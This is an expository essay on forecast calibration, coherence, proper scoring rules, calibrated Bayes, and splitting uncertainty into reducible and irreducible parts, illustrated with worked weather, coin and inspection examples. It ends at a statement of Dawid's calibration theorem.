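Dawid treats a weather forecaster's "30 per cent" as the forecaster's degree of belief in rain given what he knows that day, which may include the output of a computer model. Dawid prefers to see the number as an estimate of the event itself, which will turn out to be 1 (rain) or 0 (no rain), and thinks it is rarely appropriate to treat it as an estimate of some objective chance of rain. On this view Alice, who wanted to know her chance of dying within twelve months, can use the death rates among both smokers and marathon runners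 as evidence. Her probability is whatever she believes after taking them into account, so she doesn't have to find the one right group to count herself in.

Sometimes a frequency settles the forecast almost by itself. Suppose a forecaster knows only how often it has rained on past days. She treats the days as independent, with the same unknown chance of rain, and at the start considers every value of that chance equally likely. After r wet days out of n, her probability of rain tomorrow is

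(r + 1)/(n + 2).

Three wet days out of ten give 33 per cent, and 300 out of 1,000 give just over 30. But if she then sees a storm coming in from the sea, the record is no reason to stay at 30 per cent. The philosopher J. M. Joyce makes the general point that different states of evidence warrant different levels of confidence. He also describes obeying the laws of probability as a central norm for such beliefs.

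### The accuracy argument for coherence

The usual defence of that norm, developed by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, is that an incoherent agent will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, de Finetti worried that an agent might announce prices that reflect her guesses about her opponent, who chooses which side of each bet to take. He therefore gave a second argument in which she has no opponent and only wants a good Brier score.

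Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, illustrate the argument with two events, one of which can happen only if the other does. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95 per cent chance of heavy rain tomorrow and a 55 per cent chance of any rain. Her forecasts are incoherent, because heavy rain can't be more likely than rain. The table shows her total penalty, the sum of the two squared distances between forecast and outcome, beside the penalties for two coherent forecasts.

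| Tomorrow's weather | 95% heavy, 55% any | 60% heavy, 90% any | 75% heavy, 75% any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Light rain | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| Dry | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both coherent forecasts beat the incoherent one in every row, but neither beats the other in every row. The second is better if the rain is light, and the third is better otherwise. Predd and colleagues prove that for any incoherent set of forecasts about finitely many events, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every possible outcome. They also prove that no other set does at least as well as a coherent set in every outcome.

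The reason is easy to see if each forecast is drawn as a point in a square, with the probability of heavy rain along the bottom and the probability of any rain up the side. The three possible outcomes are the corners (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The incoherent forecast, (0.95, 0.55), lies outside the triangle. Moving it to the nearest point inside, (0.75, 0.75), brings it closer to all three corners. The penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the actual weather, so the move lowers the penalty in every case. If a forecast is already in the triangle, any move takes it further from at least one corner.

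The theorem extends from the Brier score to every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, with another measure of distance in place of the ordinary one. Schervish and colleagues show that the theorem can fail if the rule has jumps. There may then be an incoherent set of forecasts that no coherent set beats, although under mild conditions a forecast chosen partly at random still beats it.

Norton (2017) objects to the whole strategy in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*. He argues that a deductive proof can't deliver more than its premises contain, so any proof that beliefs must be probabilities has to assume something at least as strong. The choice of scoring rule is an obvious premise to suspect. Suppose the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, and someone gives 80 per cent to rain and 80 per cent to no rain. Her total penalty is 0.2 +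 0.8 = 1 whether or not it rains. For any forecast, the penalty if it rains and the penalty if it doesn't add up to 2, so no other forecast can have a lower penalty than hers in both cases. A Bayesian can reply that plain distance rewards exaggeration, so it measures accuracy poorly. But the definition of a proper rule already assumes a coherent agent, who gives p to rain and 1 − p to no rain. The scoring-rule argument works well on someone who finds the Brier score reasonable for other reasons, but probably not on anyone else.

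Coherence also doesn't rule out the forecast of the man in the Atacama desert who is 99 per cent sure of rain. No other forecast would score better than his both if it rains and if it stays dry, and if it does rain, he will score better than anyone more cautious. A Bayesian who wants to criticise him has to point to the evidence he ignores. Evidence is worth having because it can improve a forecaster's expected score. The forecaster who was 70 per cent sure of rain before she checked the barometer expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 if she doesn't look at it. If she plans to look, she expects with probability 0.7 to see it falling and say 79 per cent, and with probability 0.3 to see it steady and say 50 per cent. Her expected penalty is then about 0.193. An agent who can look at evidence for free and updates on it never expects a worse score for having looked. But the agent calculates this expectation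 from its own prior, so the calculation doesn't protect it against a bad prior.

### Calibration rewards misreporting

A scoring rule such as the Brier score gives an agent a reason to say what it believes. In 1985 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that calibration is a bad target because it gives an agent a reason to say something other than what it believes.

Suppose a forecaster has said "70 per cent" on ten days and it rained on eight of them, 10 percentage points more often than she forecast. The sky is now clear, and she believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 5 per cent. If she announces 70 per cent anyway, it will probably stay dry, and her record at 70 per cent will improve to 8 in 11, or 73 per cent. If she honestly says 5 per cent, the 10-point gap will remain unchanged.

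Over all eleven days, her expected calibration error is about 0.10 if she is honest and about 0.03 if she misreports. But misreporting raises the Brier penalty she expects for tomorrow's forecast from 0.05 to 0.47. It also leaves the commuter, who minds a soaking four times as much as carrying an umbrella, worse off. Given the honest forecast of 5 per cent, the commuter would leave the umbrella at home, for an expected loss of 0.2 units. Given a forecast of 70 per cent, the commuter carries it, for a loss of 1 unit.

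Computer scientists have recently made this complaint precise. They call a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimises her expected error by reporting them. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) finds that existing measures either are not truthful or fail other basic requirements, and that the penalty for honesty can be large. In one setting, an honest forecaster's distance from calibration over T days grows at least as fast as √T, while a strategic forecaster can hold hers to a power of the logarithm of T. The honest forecaster's error comes from chance. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, for example, the number of heads will commonly miss 5,000 by 40 or 50. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent is left with that error, though she could cancel it by watching the running total and adjusting her later forecasts.

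One remedy is to calculate the error on a random selection of days, so that a forecaster can't tell which past errors she needs to cancel. But *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that U-calibration, a measure based on the regret of people who act on the forecasts, also gives forecasters a reason to hedge by exaggerating their uncertainty, and that choosing days at random doesn't remove this incentive.

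The problem is easier when a forecaster must state all her probabilities before she learns any outcomes. For that case, *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) constructs measures that reward honesty and go to zero as the sample grows if and only if the forecaster is calibrated. The Brier score also rewards honesty, but it doesn't always go to zero for a calibrated forecaster, because a correct forecast of 50 per cent on a fair coin always scores 0.25.

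Seidenfeld's argument is therefore strong against anyone who pays or trains forecasters by calibration error alone, especially when outcomes arrive between forecasts, but much weaker against someone who rewards them by Brier score and checks calibration afterwards to see what went wrong. Dawid adds that misreporting can improve the record only to a limited extent, because an evaluator may compare forecasts with outcomes on other selections of days. In the example, the evaluator could look only at mornings with a clear sky. If a forecaster says 70 per cent on those mornings to repair her record, the evaluator will soon see that these forecasts don't match the outcomes.

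### Bad luck or inadequate knowledge

An honest forecaster still has to decide how to interpret eight wet days out of ten. Frank Lad's *The calibration question* (1984) proposes that a subjectivist may reasonably attribute particular bad experiences to luck, but must weigh this against a sense that her knowledge is inadequate.

How strongly the record counts against her forecasts depends largely on how many days it covers. If the chance of rain really was 70 per cent on each of the ten days, eight or more would be wet about 38 per cent of the time, so she has little to explain. With the same chance of rain over 100 days, 80 or more would be wet less than 2 per cent of the time.

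A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to weigh her record against her confidence in her method. Suppose she begins 90 per cent sure that her "70 per cent" days really are wet 70 per cent of the time, and allows a 10 per cent chance that she underrates rain and the true rate is 80 per cent. After eight wet days in ten, her probability that she underrates rain rises only to about 13 per cent. After 80 in 100, it is about 59 per cent. If she had begun with more confidence in her method, she would need a longer run to reach the same probability. This calculation treats her forecasts as the product of a method she can doubt, which is hard to reconcile with Dawid's theorem that a coherent forecaster is certain of her own long-run calibration.

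Lad goes further and denies that a long-run frequency is at all relevant to the probability of a particular event. He treats calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, and by his definition every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated. This removes the conflict between coherence and calibration, but it also means that the man in the Atacama desert counts as well calibrated, because he is coherent. Knowing that someone is well calibrated then no longer helps us decide whether to listen to him.

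### A coherent agent with a bad prior

That man could at least learn from a few dry weeks if his prior allowed it. The main objection to the subjective view is that a coherent agent whose prior prevents such learning can be confidently wrong forever.

Suppose a forecaster moves to a town where it rains on half the days. She is certain that the chance of rain is the same every day, independently of other days, and that it is either 10 or 20 per cent. After 100 days, 50 of them wet, she updates correctly. Each wet day doubles the odds in favour of 20 per cent over 10, and each dry day multiplies them by 8/9, so the odds have grown by a factor of about three trillion. She is now practically certain that the chance is 20 per cent, and another ten thousand days will only make her surer. Conditionalization can't correct her, because it never raises a probability from zero, and she gave zero probability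 to every chance of rain except 10 and 20 per cent.

Statisticians call her model misspecified, because its assumptions exclude the process that produces the data. If she had given some weight to every rate from 0 to 1, she would have ended up near 50 per cent. But real models nearly always leave out some part of the true process, and an analyst can't always tell which omissions matter.

The best-known reply is *calibrated Bayes*, which George Box set out in 1980 and Donald Rubin in 1984. Rubin wrote that an applied statistician should be "Bayesian in principle and calibrated to the real world in practice". *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (2025) quotes this line in support of a method for experiments that assign whole groups of people to a treatment. In *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (2014), Rubin says he has no doubt that Bayes works in principle. But statisticians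 use incorrect models, so they also need to find out how their Bayesian procedures perform over repeated use.

Roderick Little, who has promoted the approach for all of statistics, writes in *Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular* (2011) that Bayesian methods are strong at drawing conclusions under an assumed model but relatively weak at building and testing models. Frequentist methods have the opposite strengths. He therefore recommends using Bayesian methods to draw conclusions from a model and frequentist methods to check it.

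Rubin's own method of checking a model is the posterior predictive check. The analyst fits the model to the data, uses it to generate many artificial data sets, and checks whether the real data look unusual among them. Suppose it rains for ten days and then stays dry for ten. A forecaster who treats the days as independent will estimate a chance of rain near 50 per cent, which matches the overall frequency. But in artificial 20-day records from her model, the weather changes between wet and dry about nine times on average, while in the real record it changed once. She learns from this that her assumption of independence is wrong, without having considered a particular alternative.

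Another check is to simulate data from a known truth and count how often the model's 95 per cent intervals contain it. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports such an experiment for a regression model with a popular choice of prior. The reliability of the standard Bayesian intervals and regions depended on their type, the number of response variables, and how the true parameter values were set. A version adjusted to have the right coverage was reliable in every condition simulated. Further simulations showed that Bayesian inference generally isn't robust to errors in the rest of the model either.

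An analyst who runs these simulations has to decide which truths to try. The statistician Jerzy Neyman required a 95 per cent interval to succeed at least 95 per cent of the time under every truth that was possible before the data were seen. *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* recommends a less strict standard, in which a "sage" statistician needs a success rate close to 95 per cent only for the truths that could plausibly have produced the data in hand. She also has a reason to reject intervals that succeed much more often than that in the plausible cases, because they are wider than they need to be. The article contrasts her with a "rigid Bayesian", who weights the possible truths by a prior that may be unreliable.

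A calibrated Bayesian answers the objection by giving up part of the subjective view. When a posterior predictive check leads the forecaster to drop independence, she moves to a model to which she had given no probability, so she could not have reached it by conditionalizing. She is coherent within each model but not across the change. That loss seems acceptable, since the alternative is to go on saying 20 per cent. But the check needs data to compare with the model, so it is less useful to the engineer whose bridge is the only one of its design.

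### Forecasts that are safe for some uses

An analyst can ask which of a model's predictions she may rely on, rather than whether the whole model is right. In *Safe Probability*, Grünwald (2016) calls a distribution safe for a prediction task if its predictions tend to be as good as they would be if the distribution accurately described her uncertainty. A safe distribution doesn't need to be true, or even to be what she believes.

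Grünwald gives an example with two unknowns, which we can adapt to a railway. A passenger knows that 90 per cent of trains on her line arrive on time. She suspects that punctuality depends on which of two drivers is on duty, but has no idea which driver is better or by how much. Some statisticians would represent her uncertainty by the set of all probability distributions that fit the 90 per cent figure, and update each of them when she learns who is driving. Whichever driver she sees, the set then contains every probability from 0 to 100 per cent, so she seems to know less than before she looked, an effect called dilation. Grünwald suggests that she may do better to ignore the driver and keep saying 90 per cent. A strict subjective Bayesian would find this silly, believing that information is never useless, but Grünwald points out that people often do it, usually without bad results.

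Suppose she pays $8 each day for a betting ticket worth $10 if the train is on time. Using her figure of 90 per cent, she expects to gain $1 a day, and over many days she will average about that much even if some drivers are late more often than others. But betting on that figure is no longer safe if the driver affects whether she is offered the bet. One driver might work a tenth of the days and always be late. A bookmaker who knew this could offer her the ticket only on those days, and she would lose $8 every time.

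Safety comes in degrees. The strongest, which Grünwald calls validity, essentially requires the correct probability for every possible state of the evidence. Weaker degrees include being right only on average, and calibration falls in between. Good weather forecasters are often calibrated, but he thinks it quite unlikely that they also give the correct probability for every combination of pressures and temperatures, and they don't need to. Similarly, programs that sort documents by topic often assume that words occur independently of one another. That assumption works well for finding topics but would be useless for predicting the next word of a sentence, yet nothing in Bayesian inference itself separates the two uses.

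This requirement is weaker than the strict Bayesian one, under which a single distribution must serve for every question. It also allows the passenger to state a number that isn't her degree of belief, provided she believes her gains and losses don't depend on the driver. The guarantee assumes that the true distribution is in the set she started with, so a set that is too narrow can mislead her just as a bad prior can. Grünwald would like every statistical analysis to come with a statement of what it is safe for, though he concedes that his theory is currently too complicated for that.

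### Can a rational decision-maker be calibrated?

Cyan, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, has argued that the conflict between the two ideals is unavoidable. Cyan combines two results about estimating an unknown quantity from data.

A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95 per cent of repetitions of the experiment, whatever that value is. A Bayesian can also give an interval that she believes has a 95 per cent probability of containing the value. For a few kinds of data, a "matching" prior makes the two agree exactly. In general no such prior exists, and the Bayesian interval captures the true value in only approximately 95 per cent of repetitions, though the difference shrinks to zero as data accumulate.

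The second result is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive? (Part two)* explains. One rule for turning data into decisions dominates another if its average loss is never higher, whatever the truth is, and is lower under at least one possible truth. A rule that no other rule dominates is *admissible*. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, the admissible rules are exactly those that minimise expected loss for some prior. A rational agent has no reason to use a dominated rule, so it should act like a Bayesian. Bayesian intervals are generally not exactly calibrated, so Cyan concludes that a rational agent cannot always be perfectly calibrated.

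The conclusion follows only if "calibrated" means having the right success rate under every possible truth. Calibration in the sense of a track record requires much less. Suppose an inspector has to identify which of two farms sent each of 1,000 crates of apples. She knows that farm A sent 800 and farm B sent 200. A chemical test identifies the right farm 75 per cent of the time.

| Test result | Crates from A | Crates from B | Share from A |
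|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 50 | 92% |
| B | 200 | 150 | 57% |

She minimises her mistakes by always answering "farm A", with 92 or 57 per cent confidence depending on the test result. Both figures match the frequencies exactly, so optimal decisions and perfect calibration are compatible. But she is right about every crate from farm A and wrong about every crate from farm B. If she followed the test, she would be right about 75 per cent of the crates from each farm, which is the kind of guarantee a confidence interval offers, but she would make 250 mistakes instead of 200.

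Cyan accepts the underlying point in a comment, saying that Bayesian conclusions are calibrated if the priors behind them are calibrated as a group. The inspector's prior of 80 per cent meets that condition. The argument has another gap because it includes no losses for intervals, and whether one rule dominates another depends on the losses. Without them, nobody can say that a scientist who reports exact confidence intervals is using a dominated rule.

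The argument does succeed against the stronger demand that a Bayesian's intervals have exactly the stated success rate whatever the truth is. But someone who doesn't know what proportion of the crates came from each farm may still want that guarantee, because an inspector who wrongly believed that 80 per cent came from farm A would keep answering "farm A" at a port where nearly all came from farm B.

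## The case for reporting two quantities

An inspector who doubts her figure of 80 per cent for farm A could phone the farms before she labels any crates. Whether the call is worth making depends on how much of her doubt it would remove, and she can't tell that from the 80 per cent. So some statisticians and computer scientists want forecasters to report both a probability and a measure of how much of the remaining uncertainty further information would remove.

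Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone will need a cast. If the model forecasts 50 per cent, the scan may be ambiguous, so that only half of the patients with scans like it need a cast. The scan may also be clear to anyone who can read it, while the model can't distinguish a definite yes from a definite no. The forecast can be calibrated in either case, because calibration is a guarantee about the total uncertainty, whatever its source.

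### Splitting the uncertainty

The standard way to separate the two cases starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. For an event with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy of a yes-or-no forecast with probability p is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 50 per cent, where it is 0.693 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). Entropy is also the penalty an honest forecaster expects under the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that penalises her by −ln of the probability she gave to the actual outcome.

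A forecaster who is unsure of the true probability can describe her doubt with a second-order distribution, which assigns a probability to each value that the true probability might have. Her predictive probability is the average of those values. Her total uncertainty then splits in two:

entropy of the predictive probability = expected entropy once the true probability is known + the remainder.

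The expected entropy is the irreducible part, and the rest is reducible. The three coins from the beginning illustrate the split. Coin A is fair, coin B has either two heads or two tails, and coin C could have any bias, with every value equally likely.

| Coin | Forecast of heads | Total entropy | Irreducible | Reducible | Forecast after one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 1/2 |
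| B | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 1 |
| C | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.193 | 2/3 |

The ambiguous scan is like coin A, and the scan that the model can't read is like coin B. For coin C, the entropy H(p) averaged over every bias from 0 to 1 is 0.5 nats, out of a total of about 0.69, so most of the doubt about the next toss would remain even if the forecaster knew the bias.

The last column shows what she learns from seeing one head. With coin A, she learns nothing. With coin B, she learns that both sides are heads. With coin C, a head makes biases towards heads more likely. The rule used earlier for the chance of rain after r wet days out of n, (r + 1)/(n + 2), gives a 2/3 chance that the next flip is heads.

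The reducible 0.193 for coin C is what she would gain by learning the bias exactly. A single toss lowers the entropy of the next toss only from 0.693 to 0.637. Researchers disagree about whether one number can represent everything someone might learn from "more data".

### Asking, waiting and collecting data

Suppose the forecaster wins $10 if she calls the next toss correctly and loses $10 if she doesn't. She expects to break even with any of the coins. Before she calls, she can pay to watch one toss. Watching is worth nothing with coin A and $10 with coin B, because after seeing one toss of coin B she can't lose. With coin C she would call whichever side came up and be right two times in three, so watching is worth (2/3 − 1/3) × $10 = $3.33. Her forecast is 50 per cent for all three coins, so she couldn't have worked out these values from the forecast alone.

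A doctor who receives the model's forecast about an X-ray has a similar choice. Suppose a wrong decision about the cast costs 1 unit, and a specialist who can read any clear scan charges 0.1. If the doctor relies on the model's 50 per cent forecast, her expected cost is 0.5. If the scan is clear but the model can't read it, asking the specialist reduces the cost to 0.1. If the scan is ambiguous, the specialist also has to guess, and the expected cost rises to 0.6. Waiting, likewise, is worthwhile only if something relevant will come to light in the meantime. For the same reason, a developer who pays experts to label scans to train the model will probably get more for her money from scans the model can't yet read than from ambiguous ones.

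Language models have this problem with questions that have several acceptable answers. If a user asks when "the war" ended, a model may be unsure which war he means even though it can correctly say when each war ended. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a classifier that estimates how ambiguous a question is. Adding this estimate improved predictions of which answers would be wrong, even when the predictor already used all the other uncertainty measures in the study. This suggests that those measures mix ambiguity with ignorance. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) similarly tries to identify individual tokens where the model's uncertainty comes mainly from a lack of knowledge.

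However, a large reducible part doesn't always make information valuable. The commuter carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25 per cent. If she thinks the true chance is either 40 or 80 per cent, she could learn a lot by finding out which, but she would carry the umbrella in both cases. Even when information is valuable, its value isn't necessarily proportional to the reduction in entropy. The reducible part is 3.6 times as large for coin B as for coin C, but in the $10 bet, learning the exact bias is worth only twice as much, $10 for B and $5 for C.

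### Weight and resilience

The idea of a second quantity is older than the entropy formula. In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the argument for it. Probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight depends on how much relevant evidence there is. New relevant evidence may therefore lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes compares an urn known to contain equal numbers of black and white balls with one in which the proportion is unknown. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but the argument for that figure has more weight in the first.

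More evidence usually makes a degree of belief harder to shift. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (1977), in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*, called this stability resiliency, and Joyce has connected it with Keynes's weight. Suppose the forecaster tosses coin C 100 times and sees 50 heads. Her forecast for the next toss stays at 50 per cent. If the next four tosses all land heads, she moves to 52 per cent. Four heads at the beginning would have moved her to 83 per cent. The entry on *credal resilience* in Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary, notes that information is usually worth more to someone whose beliefs have little resilience.

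But weight and reducible uncertainty can rise together, because evidence sometimes gives people new reasons for doubt. Suppose the forecaster is 99 per cent sure that a coin is fair and divides the other 1 per cent equally between two heads and two tails. The reducible part is only 0.007 nats. If she learns that the coin came from a joke shop, and her confidence that it is fair drops to 50 per cent, the reducible part rises to 0.35 nats, even though she now has more evidence. Keynes makes a similar point about the margin of error in a measurement, which tends to shrink as evidence accumulates but doesn't have to.

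Keynes wasn't sure that weight had much practical significance. He thought it plausible that people should take it into account when deciding what to do, but found it hard to think of a clear example. He also saw no principle for deciding when to stop gathering evidence. One possible principle is to stop when more evidence would cost more than it is worth. In the $10 bet on coin C, watching one toss is worth $3.33. Watching two is worth no more, because the second toss either confirms the first or brings the forecaster back to 50 per cent. Watching three is worth $4. If each toss costs $1, she should pay for one and stop. This principle depends on her prior and the stakes, so it can't give a general answer to how much evidence is enough.

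Keynes returned to weight in his *General Theory*, where he warned against relying heavily on matters that are "very uncertain". As *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points out, he added in a footnote that he didn't mean "very improbable", and referred readers to his earlier chapter on weight.

### Ellsberg's urn and sets of probabilities

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. Offered the same prize for "red or yellow" or "black or yellow", many of them choose "black or yellow", which they know covers 60 balls. No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers red to black for the same prize must think red more probable, and so must also think "red or yellow" more probable than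 "black or yellow".

If these choices are reasonable, a person needs the second quantity even for a single bet. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued that the choices are not reasonable. A person who is free to choose her colour can toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Her chance of winning is then one third whatever the mixture of black and yellow balls, the same as with red. Avoiding black is more sensible if the person who filled the urn also chose the colours on offer, since he may have left out the winning balls. But an ordinary Bayesian who suspected this would give black a lower probability.

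Some philosophers and economists accept Ellsberg's choices and replace the single probability with a set of probabilities. For the urn, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. A cautious person might compare bets by their lowest probability of winning, which is 1/3 for red against 0 for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" against 1/3 for "red or yellow". This rule favors red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second, which are the popular choices.

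The width of such a set can also measure weight. The philosopher Henry Kyburg suggested a measure of this kind, and Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes’s 'Weight of arguments'*, defends it and applies it to a paradox raised by Karl Popper. A forecaster may give heads 50 per cent before she has seen any tosses and still give it 50 per cent after a million that came out even, although she has learned a great deal. If she had instead given a range, it could have narrowed from 0 to 100 per cent to one close to 50, which would show the change.

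Sets have their own problems with learning. The passenger who found out which driver was on duty ended up with a wider set, and a set can also fail to narrow when it should. Roger White and Aron Vallinder called attention to this second problem, inertia, which *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* discusses. Suppose the set for coin C includes every prior equivalent to having already seen some number of extra heads or extra tails. After 100 tosses and 50 heads, the prior with a million imaginary heads still gives heads on the next toss a probability above 99.99 per cent, and the prior with a million imaginary tails gives it less than 0.01 per cent. The forecaster can leave out the priors with the most imaginary tosses, but she needs a reason to do so. That is awkward for people who adopted sets so that their beliefs would reflect only their evidence.

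### A final bet

A strict Bayesian sees no use for a set or a second number once the time for gathering information is over. Suppose a bet pays W if an event happens and L if it doesn't, and the agent is unsure of the true probability p. The value she expects is

E[pW + (1 − p)L] = mW + (1 − m)L,

where m is the average of the possible values of p, which is her predictive probability. The spread of those values makes no difference. If she must call one toss now, she should treat the three coins alike.

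*Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence* (2013) applies this view to a scientist who measures the strength of steel without knowing how others will use the result. She should give a probability distribution over the strength, which each user can combine with their own gains and losses. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that prediction sets, which list several plausible answers instead of one, add nothing for a decision-maker who already knows the joint distribution of the features and the outcomes.

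Jessica Hullman, in *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty* (2024), finds it hard to answer the strict Bayesian in terms of losses alone, because we need only a single probability if we judge forecasts by their average loss. But she thinks a faithful summary of what forecasters know would also include their uncertainty about that probability, even though there is no observable truth to check it against. Reporting this uncertainty helps less directly, by making it easier for scientists to communicate their beliefs and find the fault when a model goes wrong.

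Keeping the two parts separate also helps someone who wants only one number at the end. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) studies ensembles, in which a developer trains several models for the same task and averages their probabilities. An average of 50 per cent may come from models that are all unsure or from confident models that disagree. Some ensembles exaggerate the uncertainty within each model and understate the uncertainty that comes from disagreement. If the developer then makes every forecast more confident, she improves the forecasts for familiar cases and worsens them for unfamiliar ones. *JUCAL* uses one constant to adjust the confidence of each model and another to adjust how far the models disagree. In preliminary experiments on sorting texts into categories, this lowered the average logarithmic penalty by up to 15 per cent compared with other calibration methods.

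### Several outcomes at once

The strict Bayesian's formula covers a bet on one outcome. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, argue that many decisions depend on several outcomes together, and that forecasts can agree about each outcome and still disagree about the combinations. For two tosses of the same coin, the joint probabilities are:

| Coin | Two heads | One of each | Two tails |
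|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The two tosses will match half the time with coin A, always with coin B, and two times in three with coin C. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a drawing that people might label a rabbit or a duck. The drawing is ambiguous if one person's label wouldn't change the network's forecast of the next person's, but the network needs more data if the first label would make it certain of the second.

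Wen and colleagues also describe a service that recommends two films to a customer, with the aim that she enjoys at least one. She belongs to one of two equally likely types. Customers of one type almost certainly enjoy the first film and dislike the second, and customers of the other type do the reverse. A third and a fourth film each have a 73 per cent chance of pleasing one type, a different type for each film, and a 50 per cent chance of pleasing the other. Each therefore has a 62 per cent chance overall, against 50 for the first two. If the service chooses the films with the best individual forecasts, it recommends the third and fourth, and the customer dislikes both about 13 per cent of the time. If it recommends the first and second, she is almost certain to enjoy one of them.

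The second quantity matters even more when an agent makes repeated choices and learns from the results. Suppose a player earns $1 for each head in ten tosses and can choose coin A or coin B for each toss. If she always tosses coin A, she expects $5. If she tries coin B first, stays with it after a head and switches to coin A after a tail, she expects $7.25. A player who knew only that both coins have a 50 per cent chance of heads would have no reason to start with B. With nineteen coins like A and one like B, a player who chose at random would need about 20 tries on average to find the one like B.

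Wen and colleagues show how accurate a forecast has to be for a given decision. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let d be the expected extra logarithmic penalty for using a forecaster's forecast instead of the ideal one. The action that looks best under her forecast then earns at most √(2d) less, on average, than the best action available. Here d is the error of an ordinary forecast if the reward depends on one outcome, and of the joint forecast of all ten if it depends on ten. The strict Bayesian's argument therefore holds for the final bet but not for the films or the choice of coins.

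For repeated choices, they analyse a version of Thompson sampling, a method in which the agent draws one set of true probabilities at random from its beliefs, takes the action that would be best if those were correct, and updates on the result. An action whose value is still in doubt therefore gets an occasional trial. With K actions and T rounds, the average shortfall per round from always taking the best action is at most

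√(K ln K / 2T) + K/√(2τ) + √(2ε),

where τ is the number of future rounds that the agent forecasts jointly and ε is the error of those forecasts. With ten actions and forecasts of one round at a time, the middle term is about 7. Nobody can lose more than 1 in a round, so the formula guarantees nothing. The agent would have to forecast 5,000 rounds jointly to bring that term down to 0.1. The theorem explains why joint forecasts help, but it probably greatly overstates how many outcomes they need to cover.

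*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compared seven ways of training networks on small artificial classification problems. The methods performed almost identically on single outcomes, with accuracy between 79.0 and 79.6 per cent and calibration error between 0.078, for a plain network, and 0.085. But on joint forecasts of ten outcomes, the error was 1.37 for the plain network, 1.36 for a popular kind of ensemble, and 0.95 for the best method, a slow approximation to full Bayesian inference. In a task of repeated choices, methods with better joint forecasts did better, while the quality of single forecasts had no significant relation to success. The problems had only two input variables, so the result shows that the difference can matter but does not estimate its size in large systems.

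A Bayesian can accept this, because her degrees of belief cover sequences of tosses as well as single ones. De Finetti proved that if she treats the order of the tosses as irrelevant, however many there are, her beliefs about sequences determine a second-order distribution over the coin's bias. For her, the second quantity summarizes beliefs she already has, so she can disagree only about whether to report it. But someone who has been told only "50 per cent" about a coin, and then sees it land heads, can't tell whether his next forecast should be 50, 67 or 100 per cent. Wen and colleagues prove a general version of this for systems that update a stored summary without returning to their old data. Such a system can forecast each new outcome nearly as well as possible only if its summary preserves nearly all the information in the data about future outcomes taken together.

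## Whether a rational agent should expect to be calibrated

A Bayesian whose beliefs cover whole sequences of outcomes also has beliefs about her own forecasting record. Before she makes her first forecast, she already has a probability that it will rain on about 70 per cent of the days to which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. In 1982 Dawid proved that, under certain conditions, coherence requires her to be certain that it will. He saw this as a problem for coherence, although it might seem to reconcile the first two views, since an agent who aims only at coherence expects to be calibrated too.

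### Dawid's theorem

The theorem concerns a forecaster who starts with a single probability distribution over everything she might ever observe. Each evening she forecasts whether it will rain the next day, and her forecast is the probability of rain given everything she has learned so far. That includes whether it rained on the days she forecast earlier, which is called outcome feedback. Her distribution can be anything that obeys the laws of probability, and she needn't think that the days are independent or alike.

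An evaluator chooses the days on which to check the forecaster. He can use any rule, as long as he decides whether to include each day by the evening before, using only what she knows then. He may pick every day with a forecast within one percentage point of 30 per cent, or every day that follows a wet one. He may not pick only the dry days, because the frequency of rain on them would be zero whatever she had forecast.

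Let n be the number of days picked so far, pₙ the fraction of them that were wet, and fₙ her average forecast for them. The theorem is:

with probability 1 according to the forecaster's own distribution, if n grows without limit, then pₙ − fₙ → 0.

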